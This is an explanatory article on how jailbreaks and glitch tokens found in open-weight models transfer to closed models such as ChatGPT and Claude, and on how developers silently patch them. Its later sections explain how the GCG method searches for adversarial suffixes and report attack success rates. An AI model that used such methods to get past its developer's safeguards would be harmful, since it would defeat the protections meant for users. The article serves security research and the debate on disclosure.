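# How developers of closed AI models respond to disclosed attacks, and what silent patching does to the evidence

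## How attacks on open models reach closed ones, and what developers can change

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, is one whose weights (the billions of numbers set during training) anyone can download, inspect and keep. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, runs on its developer's computers, and people can reach it only through the developer's app or programming interface (API). Researchers often find a weakness in an open-weight model and then show that it also affects a closed one. The closed model's developer can then change the system overnight. After that, outsiders can no longer run the original test on the original system, and what they can learn about the weakness depends on what the researchers recorded and what the developer discloses.

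Many of these weaknesses allow jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Others allow training-data extraction, in which an attacker gets a model to output parts of its training data word for word or nearly so.

### Why public weights help an attacker

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Someone who wants a jailbreak can pick a target, such as a reply that opens by agreeing to help, and add a string of arbitrary tokens to the request. If they have the model's weights, they can compute a gradient to estimate which substitute token at each position in the string would most raise the target's probability. They test the most promising substitutions, keep the best one and repeat, often hundreds of times. A closed model's API returns finished text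 and at most a few probabilities, which isn't enough to compute the gradient.

Some developers of open-weight models also publish the training data, so a researcher who suspects that a model has memorised a passage can search the data for it. Researchers can also run unlimited queries on a model on their own machine, without the developer logging them and without an account that could be closed. The copy doesn't change after the download.

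Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe gradient search over text as close to random search and note that people writing prompts by hand still find stronger attacks. Attackers can also refine a prompt for one particular request through the API alone. But according to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), they had no way to make a universal jailbreak, one string that works on almost any forbidden request, for large closed models without weights. This is why they develop such jailbreaks on open-weight models and then use them on closed ones. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes this transfer to different models coming to encode text in similar ways internally. In its experiments, distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, also made jailbreaks transfer more often.

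### Three kinds of transfer

An attack, method or prediction transfers when it is developed on one model and succeeds on another. The three leave different evidence, so it helps to distinguish them.

In same-string transfer, an input that works on an open model also works, unchanged, on a closed one. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues found that strings built on open-weight models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Success varies widely with the target. For *TAO-Attack* (2026), researchers optimised a single suffix on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, using 25 requests and 500 steps, and sent it unchanged to four closed models. Its attack success rate (the share of test requests on which an attack works, as scored by a stated judge) was 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.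 Vicuna's makers had trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so distillation may explain part of the gap. Readable text can transfer too, not just gibberish. The conversational templates in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), developed against one open-weight model, succeeded at high rates on closed frontier models without adaptation.

A result like this proves that a specific input worked against a specific system on a specific day. It suggests a shared weakness but is weak evidence of severity. Rando and colleagues point out that many automated judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. It is also the easiest result to undo, because a developer can block the string. Zou and colleagues told the companies before publishing and expected some of their exact strings to stop working.

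In method transfer, researchers validate a procedure on open-weight models and then run it afresh on the closed one, often with different inputs. Training-data extraction can work this way. When an open-weight model's training data are public, researchers can check each output against them and measure how often the procedure gives false positives. The closed model's training data are secret, so researchers need a substitute, such as a large collection of web text. If the substitute check is sound, a positive result proves that the closed model has the same type of weakness. Blocking one input does not fix that weakness, because the procedure can generate others.

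In predictive transfer, researchers work out why an open-weight model misbehaves, infer that a closed model with the same component should misbehave too, and test for it. For example, if two models share a tokeniser (the vocabulary and rules that cut text into tokens), a token that triggers errors in one may also trigger them in the other. If the closed model misbehaves as predicted, that is good evidence for the explanation, because the prediction could have failed. A negative result is hard to interpret, because the closed model may never have had the weakness or its developer may already have removed it.

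### Where a developer can intervene

A closed model is a system of several layers, and a developer can stop an attack at any of them.

| Place | What the developer does | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retrains the model so that it responds differently | A new version name, if the developer issues one; otherwise only different answers |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) | Adds or rewrites an instruction | Different answers, perhaps in the app and not through the API |
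| Input and output filters | Runs separate software that blocks a prompt or cuts off a reply | Sometimes a distinct error or a broken-off answer; sometimes an ordinary-looking refusal |
| API features | Removes or limits a setting, or returns less information | Error messages and changed documentation |
| Account rules | Forbids a kind of testing, then warns or suspends users | The published terms; enforcement only on one's own account |
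| Retirement | Withdraws the model | Usually an announcement; requests to the old name fail |

The top three rows are a problem because a change to the weights, the system prompt or a filter can look the same from outside. In each case, a prompt that worked last week can get a different answer. Some developers offer snapshots, which are dated versions of a closed model under a fixed name. Snapshots help rule out changes to the weights, but they don't guarantee that the filters around the model have stayed the same.

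Customers of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, can see some of what its filters do, but probably not all of it. The model's strongest protections run in classifiers, separate programs that sort text by risk, and Anthropic tells API customers to plan for refusals from them, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. So a customer can sometimes tell a filter's refusal from the model's own. But Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic sorts cyber-related prompts into ones it allows, monitors or blocks, and a monitored prompt presumably gets the same reply as an allowed one.

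Results can also depend on how people reach the model. Zou and colleagues got their ChatGPT examples through the API and warned that the public website might behave differently. Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API or other companies' products. If a report gives only the model's name, nobody can later establish which system failed. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the name or leave the other details to free text.

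### The software custom, and what is missing from it

Ordinary software has a settled custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed period, often 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, follows a strict version. It reports a flaw privately and gives the vendor 90 days to fix it. If a fix reaches users in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, or up to 14 days later if the fix is nearly ready. If the vendor declines to fix the flaw, the team publishes immediately. By July 2025, it had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before users had a patch. Earlier, when vendors chose the publication date, many fixes took over six months.

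Disclosure practice is still changing. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would disclose that it had reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, last updated on 3 November 2026, lists the vendor, product and dates, but no technical details. From January 2027, Anthropic will cut its disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for high-severity flaws it reports to other companies, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. That rule does not cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

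A public advisory follows the fix, usually with a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, an international catalogue of security flaws. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a record must identify at least one affected product and should identify the fixed versions. Someone reading it years later can often find the vulnerable version, install it and run the attack. The patch is also evidence, because attackers and researchers compare the code before and after it. Google Project Zero therefore treats a public code fix as disclosure even if nobody has marked it as a security change.

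When a flaw in hosted software is fixed, customers have nothing to install. Cloud providers used to keep quiet about these fixes unless customers needed to act, as Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges. TechTarget quoted Nir Ohfeld, a researcher at the security company Wiz, as saying that without a name for a flaw, people cannot discuss it or learn whether it exposed them. In June 2024 Microsoft began assigning public ID numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers didn't need to act. Google Cloud also numbers its critical flaws, SecurityWeek reported.

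Model behaviour has mostly stayed outside that reform. OpenAI can issue CVE numbers for its own products, but its published policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks and policy bypasses, which it directs to other channels. The company also generally doesn't reserve numbers for problems on its servers. Anthropic gained the same authority in July 2026 for its software, services and open-source projects, according to Callahan. The CVE Program does not let an issuer refuse a number solely because the technology is AI or runs in the cloud. However, it advises against counting the bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability, and a safety filter seems to fit that description well.

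NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers belong to the software around a model, not to the model itself. It considers memorised data and susceptibility to adversarial inputs to be statistical properties that application designers must allow for. A working group of the CVE programme similarly told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications. By contrast, the evaluation group Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and tells developers about them in advance. NVIDIA's argument bears on whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, but it does not settle whether a developer that changes a model after a report should record the date.

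Private reporting is the part of the disclosure custom with the nearest equivalent for AI models. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no reporting channel, but only 8% of model providers lacked one. Jailbreaks were in scope in 27% of cases, compared with 90% for model extraction (copying a model by querying it). The 90-day window applies where researchers impose it. When a developer changes a model, there is usually no public advisory, numbered record or old version to test.

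Attacks that transfer between models are harder to report, because one attack may concern five companies. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder must write to each company. Many researchers tell one developer or none, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025).

Developers have begun work on a shared scale for the severity of attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that no agreed framework existed and published a draft. The draft's proposed axes are capability gain, the breadth of that gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability (Quartz, 2026). *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating modelled on the one for software flaws. A severity score would help companies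 decide what to fix first, but nobody could learn from it when an attack stopped working.

### Silent patches

A silent patch is a change a developer makes that stops a reported attack, without public notice of what changed or when. Outsiders can usually only infer a silent patch when they re-test the published attack on the same named system later and it fails, with no announcement to explain why. This is weak evidence of a deliberate fix, because the developer may have retrained the model for unrelated reasons. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a single failure may be luck.

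Developers can have good reasons not to announce a fix. Attackers can learn from a notice that a weakness existed and roughly where, and close variants may still work if the fix covers only the reported string. OpenAI asks finders to keep a security flaw private until it is fixed or sufficiently mitigated, because it says this helps protect users. The argument for silence is stronger for hosted models than for ordinary software. Google Project Zero publishes soon after a fix partly because attackers reconstruct the flaw from the patch anyway, but nobody outside the developer can take apart a patch to a hosted model.

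Many fixes are also too routine to announce, and customers have nothing to install. A developer may add reported attacks to the next round of training along with much else, and be unable to tell later which update stopped which attack.

These reasons support withholding details for a time, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the date or the general type of attack once the researchers have published. Project Zero's public list shows that a notice can be nearly empty and still establish a date. Rando and colleagues, two of the four at Anthropic, complain that research on closed systems becomes very hard to reproduce without such notices, though they grant that complex and obscure defences have protected users.

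### How developers respond

Developers can respond to an attack in several ways, and they can combine them. Quiet mitigation is a silent patch made through the weights, the system prompt or a filter. An interface change removes or restricts the feature that the attack relied on, and it tends to leave a public trace because it can break customers' programs. A developer can also enforce its terms of service by warning the tester or suspending their account, but this may leave the weakness in place.

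A developer can also accept that something happened but dispute that the attack represents ordinary use, or that it matters much. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide to comply with a government order prompted by a reported jailbreak. It objected publicly that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, and it described the behaviour as a routine capability of competing models, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Outsiders can judge such an objection only if they know how many attempts the researchers made and how unusual the prompts were.

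Some developers pay a bounty for reports, under terms that may limit what the finder can publish. Finally, a developer may retire the model. Companies routinely do this to cut costs or because a better model has arrived, so the timing may have nothing to do with an attack. But once the old model is gone from the API, nobody outside the company can retest it.

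## Glitch tokens found with GPT-2 and GPT-J, 2023

In January 2023, two researchers studying the public weights of GPT-2 and GPT-J came across odd strings, now called glitch tokens, that OpenAI's closed models could not repeat. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp". A month later ChatGPT could repeat the strings, and OpenAI had not explained why.

Developers usually choose a model's vocabulary of tokens before they train the model. They start with single bytes and repeatedly merge neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a sample of text, so a common enough string becomes one token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). Training adjusts the embedding when the token appears in the training text.

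This goes wrong when a string is common in the text behind the vocabulary but almost absent from the training text. Willison (2023) noted that " davidjl" has its own token, and that a Reddit user called davidjl123 had made 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together. " SolidGoldMagikarp" seems to come from the same forum. If a developer leaves such pages out of the training text, the token's embedding hardly moves from its starting value and means almost nothing to the model. The model can't use the letters either, because it receives the whole string as a single unit.

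### From GPT-J's embeddings to ChatGPT

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins describe finding the strings by accident. At SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, they were sorting tokens with similar embeddings into clusters. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre. The same few unfamiliar strings kept coming up in different clusters. In GPT-J, these strings lay close to the average of all the embeddings. Web searches explained little, so the pair asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute".

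They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, to repeat every token in the vocabulary, with the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero. It failed on a few thousand. They gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. In 241 cases the models were "merely confused", often because the token was a word ending that they completed, turning "ysics" into "physics". The other 133 or so drew evasions, unrelated words or insults. The pair later extended this second group to 141.

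GPT-3's weights were secret, but it shared GPT-2's vocabulary, and GPT-J used the same one with some padding. If a mismatch between vocabulary and training text causes the fault, GPT-3 should therefore fail on many of the strings that GPT-J had barely learned. In the published list of the 50 tokens nearest the average in GPT-J, 13 have no printable form, and the other 37 all appear on the published list of 141 tokens that caused faults in the closed models. If the lists were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 0.1 tokens.

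Rumbelow and Watkins already knew the GPT-J names when they sorted the closed models' answers, so the test was not blind, and they arrived at their explanation after seeing the failures. But anyone with an account could check the answers, and others reported the same ones. In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a thread from 2 February, a user reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 answered "distribute" and text-davinci-002 answered "disperse". EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes using the strings to identify which base model each of OpenAI's instruction-following models came from, because their odd answers resembled the base model's. So the fault probably arose in the first stage of training, as the vocabulary explanation implies.

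### The change in February 2023

ChatGPT's responses to the strings changed even before the strings stopped working. It first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", a couple of weeks later as "406", and then stalled at the opening quotation mark. Rumbelow and Watkins did much of their testing through the API partly because ChatGPT was "changing daily, and in a rather opaque way".

On 14 February 2023 they updated their post to note that ChatGPT "appears to have been patched". In a comment on their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Watkins wrote that this had happened overnight. He added that the GPT-3 models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying its API models, were as glitchy as before. Neither post cites a notice from OpenAI. The pair inferred a patch because their results had stopped replicating.

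Watkins later came to doubt that there had been a patch. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, published in April, Watkins (2023) still wrote of a patch, though he guessed that ChatGPT now received the string in his title as three ordinary tokens instead of one. By January 2024, in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, Watkins (2024) thought OpenAI had probably just replaced the model behind ChatGPT with one that used a newer vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. That vocabulary would split the old strings into familiar pieces, so the fault would disappear even if nobody had tried to fix it.

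The later explanation is probably right. It accounts for the strings recovering together and for the API models, which kept the old vocabulary, staying glitchy. A filter on ChatGPT alone could also explain both. But in June 2023, Willison reported that GPT-4 still garbled " davidjl", a string on the published list. If OpenAI had been blocking that list across its products, it would presumably have blocked this string too. GPT-3.5, the model family behind the free ChatGPT, also turned out to have glitch tokens from the newer vocabulary.

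However, Watkins inferred the date of the switch between vocabularies from the day ChatGPT's answers changed, so the timing isn't separate evidence that the switch happened. Both vocabularies are public, so anyone can still check how each divides " SolidGoldMagikarp". To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to disclose which vocabulary ChatGPT was using on 13 February. If Watkins is right, the switch had the effect of a silent patch, though that wasn't its purpose.

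The API models kept misbehaving for most of another year, though their behavior changed somewhat. In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta had answered one string of question marks and hyphens with the same insult every time. Late in the year, Watkins ran the prompt again under the same model name and got the insult in about 3% of attempts. In the rest, the model repeated the string correctly, which he had believed it could not do. Watkins suspected that OpenAI had trained the model further, but doubted that it had done so because of glitch tokens. He and Rumbelow had earlier guessed that these strings leave several answers almost equally likely. If so, a small change in how OpenAI's computers did the arithmetic might also explain the difference.

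By then, someone online had suggested that the pair had made up their findings. Watkins had not worried at first, because anyone could check the findings in the Playground. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the GPT-3 models, he started making screen recordings. In an email that a user quoted in *Old models are already gone*, OpenAI told customers that models including davinci and text-davinci-003 would be inaccessible after 4 January 2024.

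### What the open models still show

Anyone can still download GPT-2 and GPT-J and reproduce the fault. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins gave each model three examples of a string being repeated, then one of 85 glitch tokens to repeat. GPT-J repeated only 17 of the 85, but it repeated all 100 ordinary words and all 100 nonsense strings used for comparison. The nonsense strings were just as unfamiliar as the glitch tokens, but each reached the model as several well-trained tokens. The smallest GPT-2 model repeated 18 of the 85 glitch tokens, and the largest, GPT-2 XL, repeated 43.

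The pair estimated that about 15% of the answers that the GPT-3 model davinci-instruct-beta gave to these prompts contained " newcom", a token that is not itself glitchy. They saw no sign of this in the open models GPT-2 and GPT-J. To investigate, they would have needed GPT-3's embeddings, which OpenAI had not released when it retired the GPT-3 models.

The explanation has held up better than the individual observations. Some of the strings are names from a Japanese mobile game, and Watkins reports that a reader found garbled text dumps from the game in the public part of the text used to build the vocabulary. *A new class of glitch tokens* describes a 2024 review of the pair's full list that traced the source of almost every string. This confirms where the strings came from, which is half of the explanation. The other half, that the strings were rare in training, is hard to check for GPT-3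 because its training data are not public.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024), who worked at the AI company Cohere, tested that half on open-weight models. They wanted an automatic way to find under-trained tokens, which a model has rarely or never seen in training. Their method first ranks tokens using the model's weights. Many developers apply weight decay during training, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each step. The embedding of a token that never appears either shrinks or stays at its small starting value, so the shortest embeddings are the most suspicious.

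This does not work for models that use one set of embeddings both to read tokens and to predict them, because every prediction during training changes the whole set. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused. They then measure the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between that average and the embedding of each remaining token, and treat tokens with a low distance as suspicious.

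Next they test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts that make a model almost certain to repeat a normal token. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on all three. For OLMo, whose training data are public, the ranking closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. When they tested nearly the whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens. Testing only the most suspicious 2% would have caught more than 90% of those 191.

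Their results also show what happens when developers reuse a vocabulary.

| Model | Where its vocabulary came from | Tokens confirmed, of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, with additions | 556 of 2,540 |

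The best evidence that glitch tokens depend on training data comes from comparing GPT-NeoX and OLMo. They share a vocabulary, but OLMo's developers trained it on different data, and it has nearly 18 times as many confirmed glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo also confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. So researchers can use a shared vocabulary to choose which strings to try on a closed model, but whether those strings cause failures depends on that model's training.

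### Closed models since 2023

Land and Bartolo could not rank tokens in closed models, so they tried likely strings by hand. They asked each model to reformat a short piece of code and copy the strings in it exactly. For OpenAI's models, they took candidates from open-weight models that used GPT-4's vocabulary. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these candidates. GPT-4o had a new vocabulary, which contained new glitch tokens.

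Researchers tested Anthropic's models using the tokeniser the company had published for Claude 2, looking for long tokens that were fragments of even longer ones. Some of these tokens caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, for which Anthropic's notes describe that tokeniser as inaccurate. ChatGPT's recovery in February 2023 fits the same pattern, in which the old strings stop working when a new model has a new vocabulary. These were spot checks, so they can't show how common the fault was in any closed model.

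Most later detection methods need the weights too. GlitchHunter works from a graph of the embeddings, and GlitchMiner uses gradients to find tokens that leave the model most uncertain, according to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025). The method in *AnomaLLMy* (2024) is an exception, because it searches for anomalous tokens in GPT-4 through the API.

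OpenAI has since made glitch tokens in its closed models easier to predict again. Its open-weight gpt-oss models use a tokeniser that extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini, according to the *gpt-oss* model card. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the published weights to argue that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. A reader objected that embedding size reflects many factors and that the conclusion needed control experiments.

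Glitch tokens still turn up in recent models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and reports finding 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, about 17% of its vocabulary. Its definition is much broader than Land and Bartolo's, because it includes any token that the model fails to repeat or spell, or whose characters it fails to count.

Tang and colleagues also devised a repair that changes neither the model nor its tokeniser. Before the model reads a prompt, their software replaces each known glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. Across ten open-weight models, this fixed 85% of the glitch tokens and broke no normal ones. A cruder repair, deleting the merge rules that create the glitch tokens, fixed around 40% in two models but made 6 to 10% of normal tokens fail.

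The developer of a closed model could make the same substitution without releasing a new version, and users would see only a correct answer. On an open-weight model, anyone can turn off the substitution and see the fault again.

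## Adversarial suffixes that transferred to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, 2023

On 27 July 2023, five months after the glitch tokens stopped causing errors in ChatGPT, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and two company laboratories published a method that builds jailbreaks automatically. It generates a suffix of mostly meaningless text, which a user adds after a forbidden request. Suffixes built on the open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and, much less often, Claude 2. Later studies reached different conclusions about how general the result was. OpenAI has since shut down both of its models that the researchers tested.

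### How the search works

Zou and colleagues call their method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It applies the gradient search described earlier to a 20-token suffix. The search looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. If the target were only a word of agreement, without the restatement, the search might find a suffix that makes the model drop the request and agree to something harmless, such as telling a joke.

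The software searches for a suffix that reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to this opening. The gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping a token, because it describes tiny changes and a swap is a large one. So at each of 500 steps, the software uses the gradient to shortlist 256 substitutes for each token, draws 512 substitutions at random from the lists, and computes the true loss for each.

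An earlier method called AutoPrompt works almost the same way as GCG, but it picks one position before each step and tries substitutes only there. This difference had a large effect. When the researchers tried to make Llama 2 output exact harmful strings, GCG succeeded on 57% of them and AutoPrompt on 3%.

The researchers searched for a single suffix that would work on many requests by looking for substitutions that lowered the total loss across 25 of them. They began with one request and added another whenever the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. A suffix that gets a model to agree to 25 different requests can't depend much on the wording of any one of them. On 100 requests not used in the search, a suffix built on Vicuna succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna, and one built on Llama 2 succeeded 84% of the time against Llama 2.

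The researchers extended this to several models by also adding up the losses across models. They built two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on those two plus two Guanaco models. A suffix that works on all four models probably exploits something they have in common, which other models may also have. The open models had to share a vocabulary so that the software could combine their gradients, but the closed models could use different vocabularies because they receive the suffix as ordinary text and tokenize it themselves.

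The suffixes' success on closed models rose during the first half of a search and then began to fall, while the loss on the open models levelled off. Zou and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which the suffix begins to exploit quirks of the models used to build it.

### What the paper reported for closed models

The researchers tested the suffixes on 388 new requests. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. PaLM 2 was the Google model behind Bard at the time.

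| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The request, asking for a reply that opens with agreement | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
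| The three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| All four in turn, counting any success | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The headline figures come from the bottom row, so they apply to an attacker who gets four tries. No single suffix worked on more than about a third of requests to GPT-4. Joining the suffixes raised the success rate a great deal on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long combined suffix and responded with a request for clarification.

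The figure for PaLM 2 isn't comparable with the others. The researchers set the temperature to zero for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so each prompt got one essentially fixed answer. They left PaLM 2 at its default settings and counted a prompt as a success if any of eight answers complied.

The Claude 2 figure amounts to 8 requests out of 388. For the paper's main example of a harmful answer from Claude 2, the researchers did not rely on a suffix alone. They first engaged the model in a word game that replaced key terms in the request. They noted that Claude's website, unlike the API, seemed to filter requests before passing them to the model. The evidence for transfer to Claude therefore comes mostly from the model labelled Claude 1, which they accessed as claude-instant-1.

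Zou and colleagues did not take the lower attack success rates for GPT-4 and Claude 2 as proof of better defences, because Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations may have favoured attacks on GPT-3.5. They suggested testing this by building similar imitations of GPT-4 and Claude and checking whether suffixes made on those worked better.

The paper also reports inconsistent attack success rates for OpenAI's models. The table gives 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but the overview of results gives 87.9% and 53.6%, and the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the pair. The table and the overview differ by 5 requests for GPT-3.5 and 26 for GPT-4, enough to change whether the attack worked on more than half of the requests to GPT-4. Perhaps the researchers re-ran or re-scored the test between drafts and didn't update all the old numbers.

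Outsiders can no longer settle the matter by rerunning the test. The researchers used two snapshots, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the GPT-3.5 snapshot as shut down on 13 September 2024 and the GPT-4 one on 26 March 2026. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown by asking its sales team.

The attack could be re-run on the GPT-4 snapshot for more than two and a half years, though not necessarily with the same suffixes, because the paper avoids quoting them in full. Metz (2023) wrote in the *New York Times* that the researchers revealed some suffixes and held back others to limit misuse.

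It is also unclear how the replies were scored. According to the paper, a reply counts as a success if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the request, which may take human judgment to decide. But Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, describe the measure as a search for phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) used GCG to attack a small open-weight Qwen model. The success rate was 93% by phrase search but 63% when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful. If Zou and colleagues relied on the phrase search, their figures probably overstate how often the models gave harmful answers, which would matter more than the disagreement between the table and the text.

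### Disclosure and the companies' replies

The researchers told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about their methods earlier in the week of publication, Metz reported. The paper also names Meta. The companies therefore had a few days' notice, whereas software vendors often get 90 days. Zou and colleagues defended publishing by arguing that the techniques were straightforward, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any dedicated team would eventually find them. They also thought the immediate harm would be small, because people were already sharing many handwritten jailbreaks.

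The researchers expected and hoped that the companies would block their examples, but they doubted that this would fix the underlying weakness. Experts had failed for nearly a decade to stop similar attacks on image recognition systems. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that "there is no obvious solution" and that he could quickly make as many new suffixes as he liked.

All three companies sent Metz a statement. Hannah Wong of OpenAI thanked the researchers for disclosing the attacks and said the company was consistently working to make its models more robust against them. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said the company was researching ways to block such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". Elijah Lawal of Google said that Bard already had important guardrails, which Google would continue to improve. None of the three disputed the findings or mentioned a specific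 fix, an affected version or a date.

Metz wrote only that the companies could block the particular suffixes in the paper. *Wired* reported that each company had done so and that new suffixes still worked. By *Wired*'s account, these were silent patches that the press made public. Such blocks can leave the model unchanged, so they are not evidence that the models had become harder to attack. They also made the published suffixes useless for measuring progress, because a refusal in August 2023 would have shown only that the suffix was blocked.

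### How general was the result?

Meade and colleagues repeated the search in 2024 with the same three groups of open models, building three new suffixes on each group. They tested these suffixes on 13 open-weight models. They measured how much the suffixes raised the success rate compared with sending the same requests without one, and used another model, Llama Guard, to classify answers as harmful or not.

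Suffixes transferred inconsistently between models. Some worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase in attack success rate was zero on one model from each of the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Suffixes built on the smaller Llama 2 chat model did not reliably work on the larger one, or vice versa. Even suffixes built on the larger Llama 2 model raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average.

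The developers of the models that resisted had used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. The vulnerable models had mostly learned to refuse by imitating example answers. To test the difference, Meade and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 2 on answers from the Llama 2 chat model. The copy refused harmful requests almost as consistently as the original, but it was far easier to break with a suffix. Vicuna is also an imitation model, so its near-total failure under attack is weak evidence of how well other models would resist.

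Part of this dispute is about the word "universal". Zou and colleagues mainly used it for a suffix that works on many requests, while Meade and colleagues used it for one that works on many models. The Zou results already showed uneven transfer between models, with a 2.1% success rate on Claude 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the earlier results and said their own did not contradict them. They argued that GCG does not reliably find widely transferable suffixes, not that none exist. Two runs with the same settings can produce suffixes of very different strength, so they wanted researchers to report the number of runs.

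Meade and colleagues' results on closed models support the original paper more than the title of their own paper suggests. New suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5, as Zou and colleagues had found, though GPT-3.5 also had preference training. The suffixes transferred little to GPT-4. Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from either result, because OpenAI might have patched the models without their knowledge and they could not see its filters or system prompts.

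The suffixes were new, so a block on the published strings can't explain their poor result on GPT-4. OpenAI might have added a broader defence or changed the model in other ways, or the new suffixes might have been weak. The result on GPT-3.5 is easier to interpret, because a second team built its own suffixes after the companies had learned of the method, and those suffixes still worked.

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, then reported much better transfer to newer closed models. They built 50 suffixes on one open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, each using a single request, then tried the best one on 50 new requests. It succeeded on 76% with GPT-4o, 66% with o3-mini and 48% with o1-preview. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

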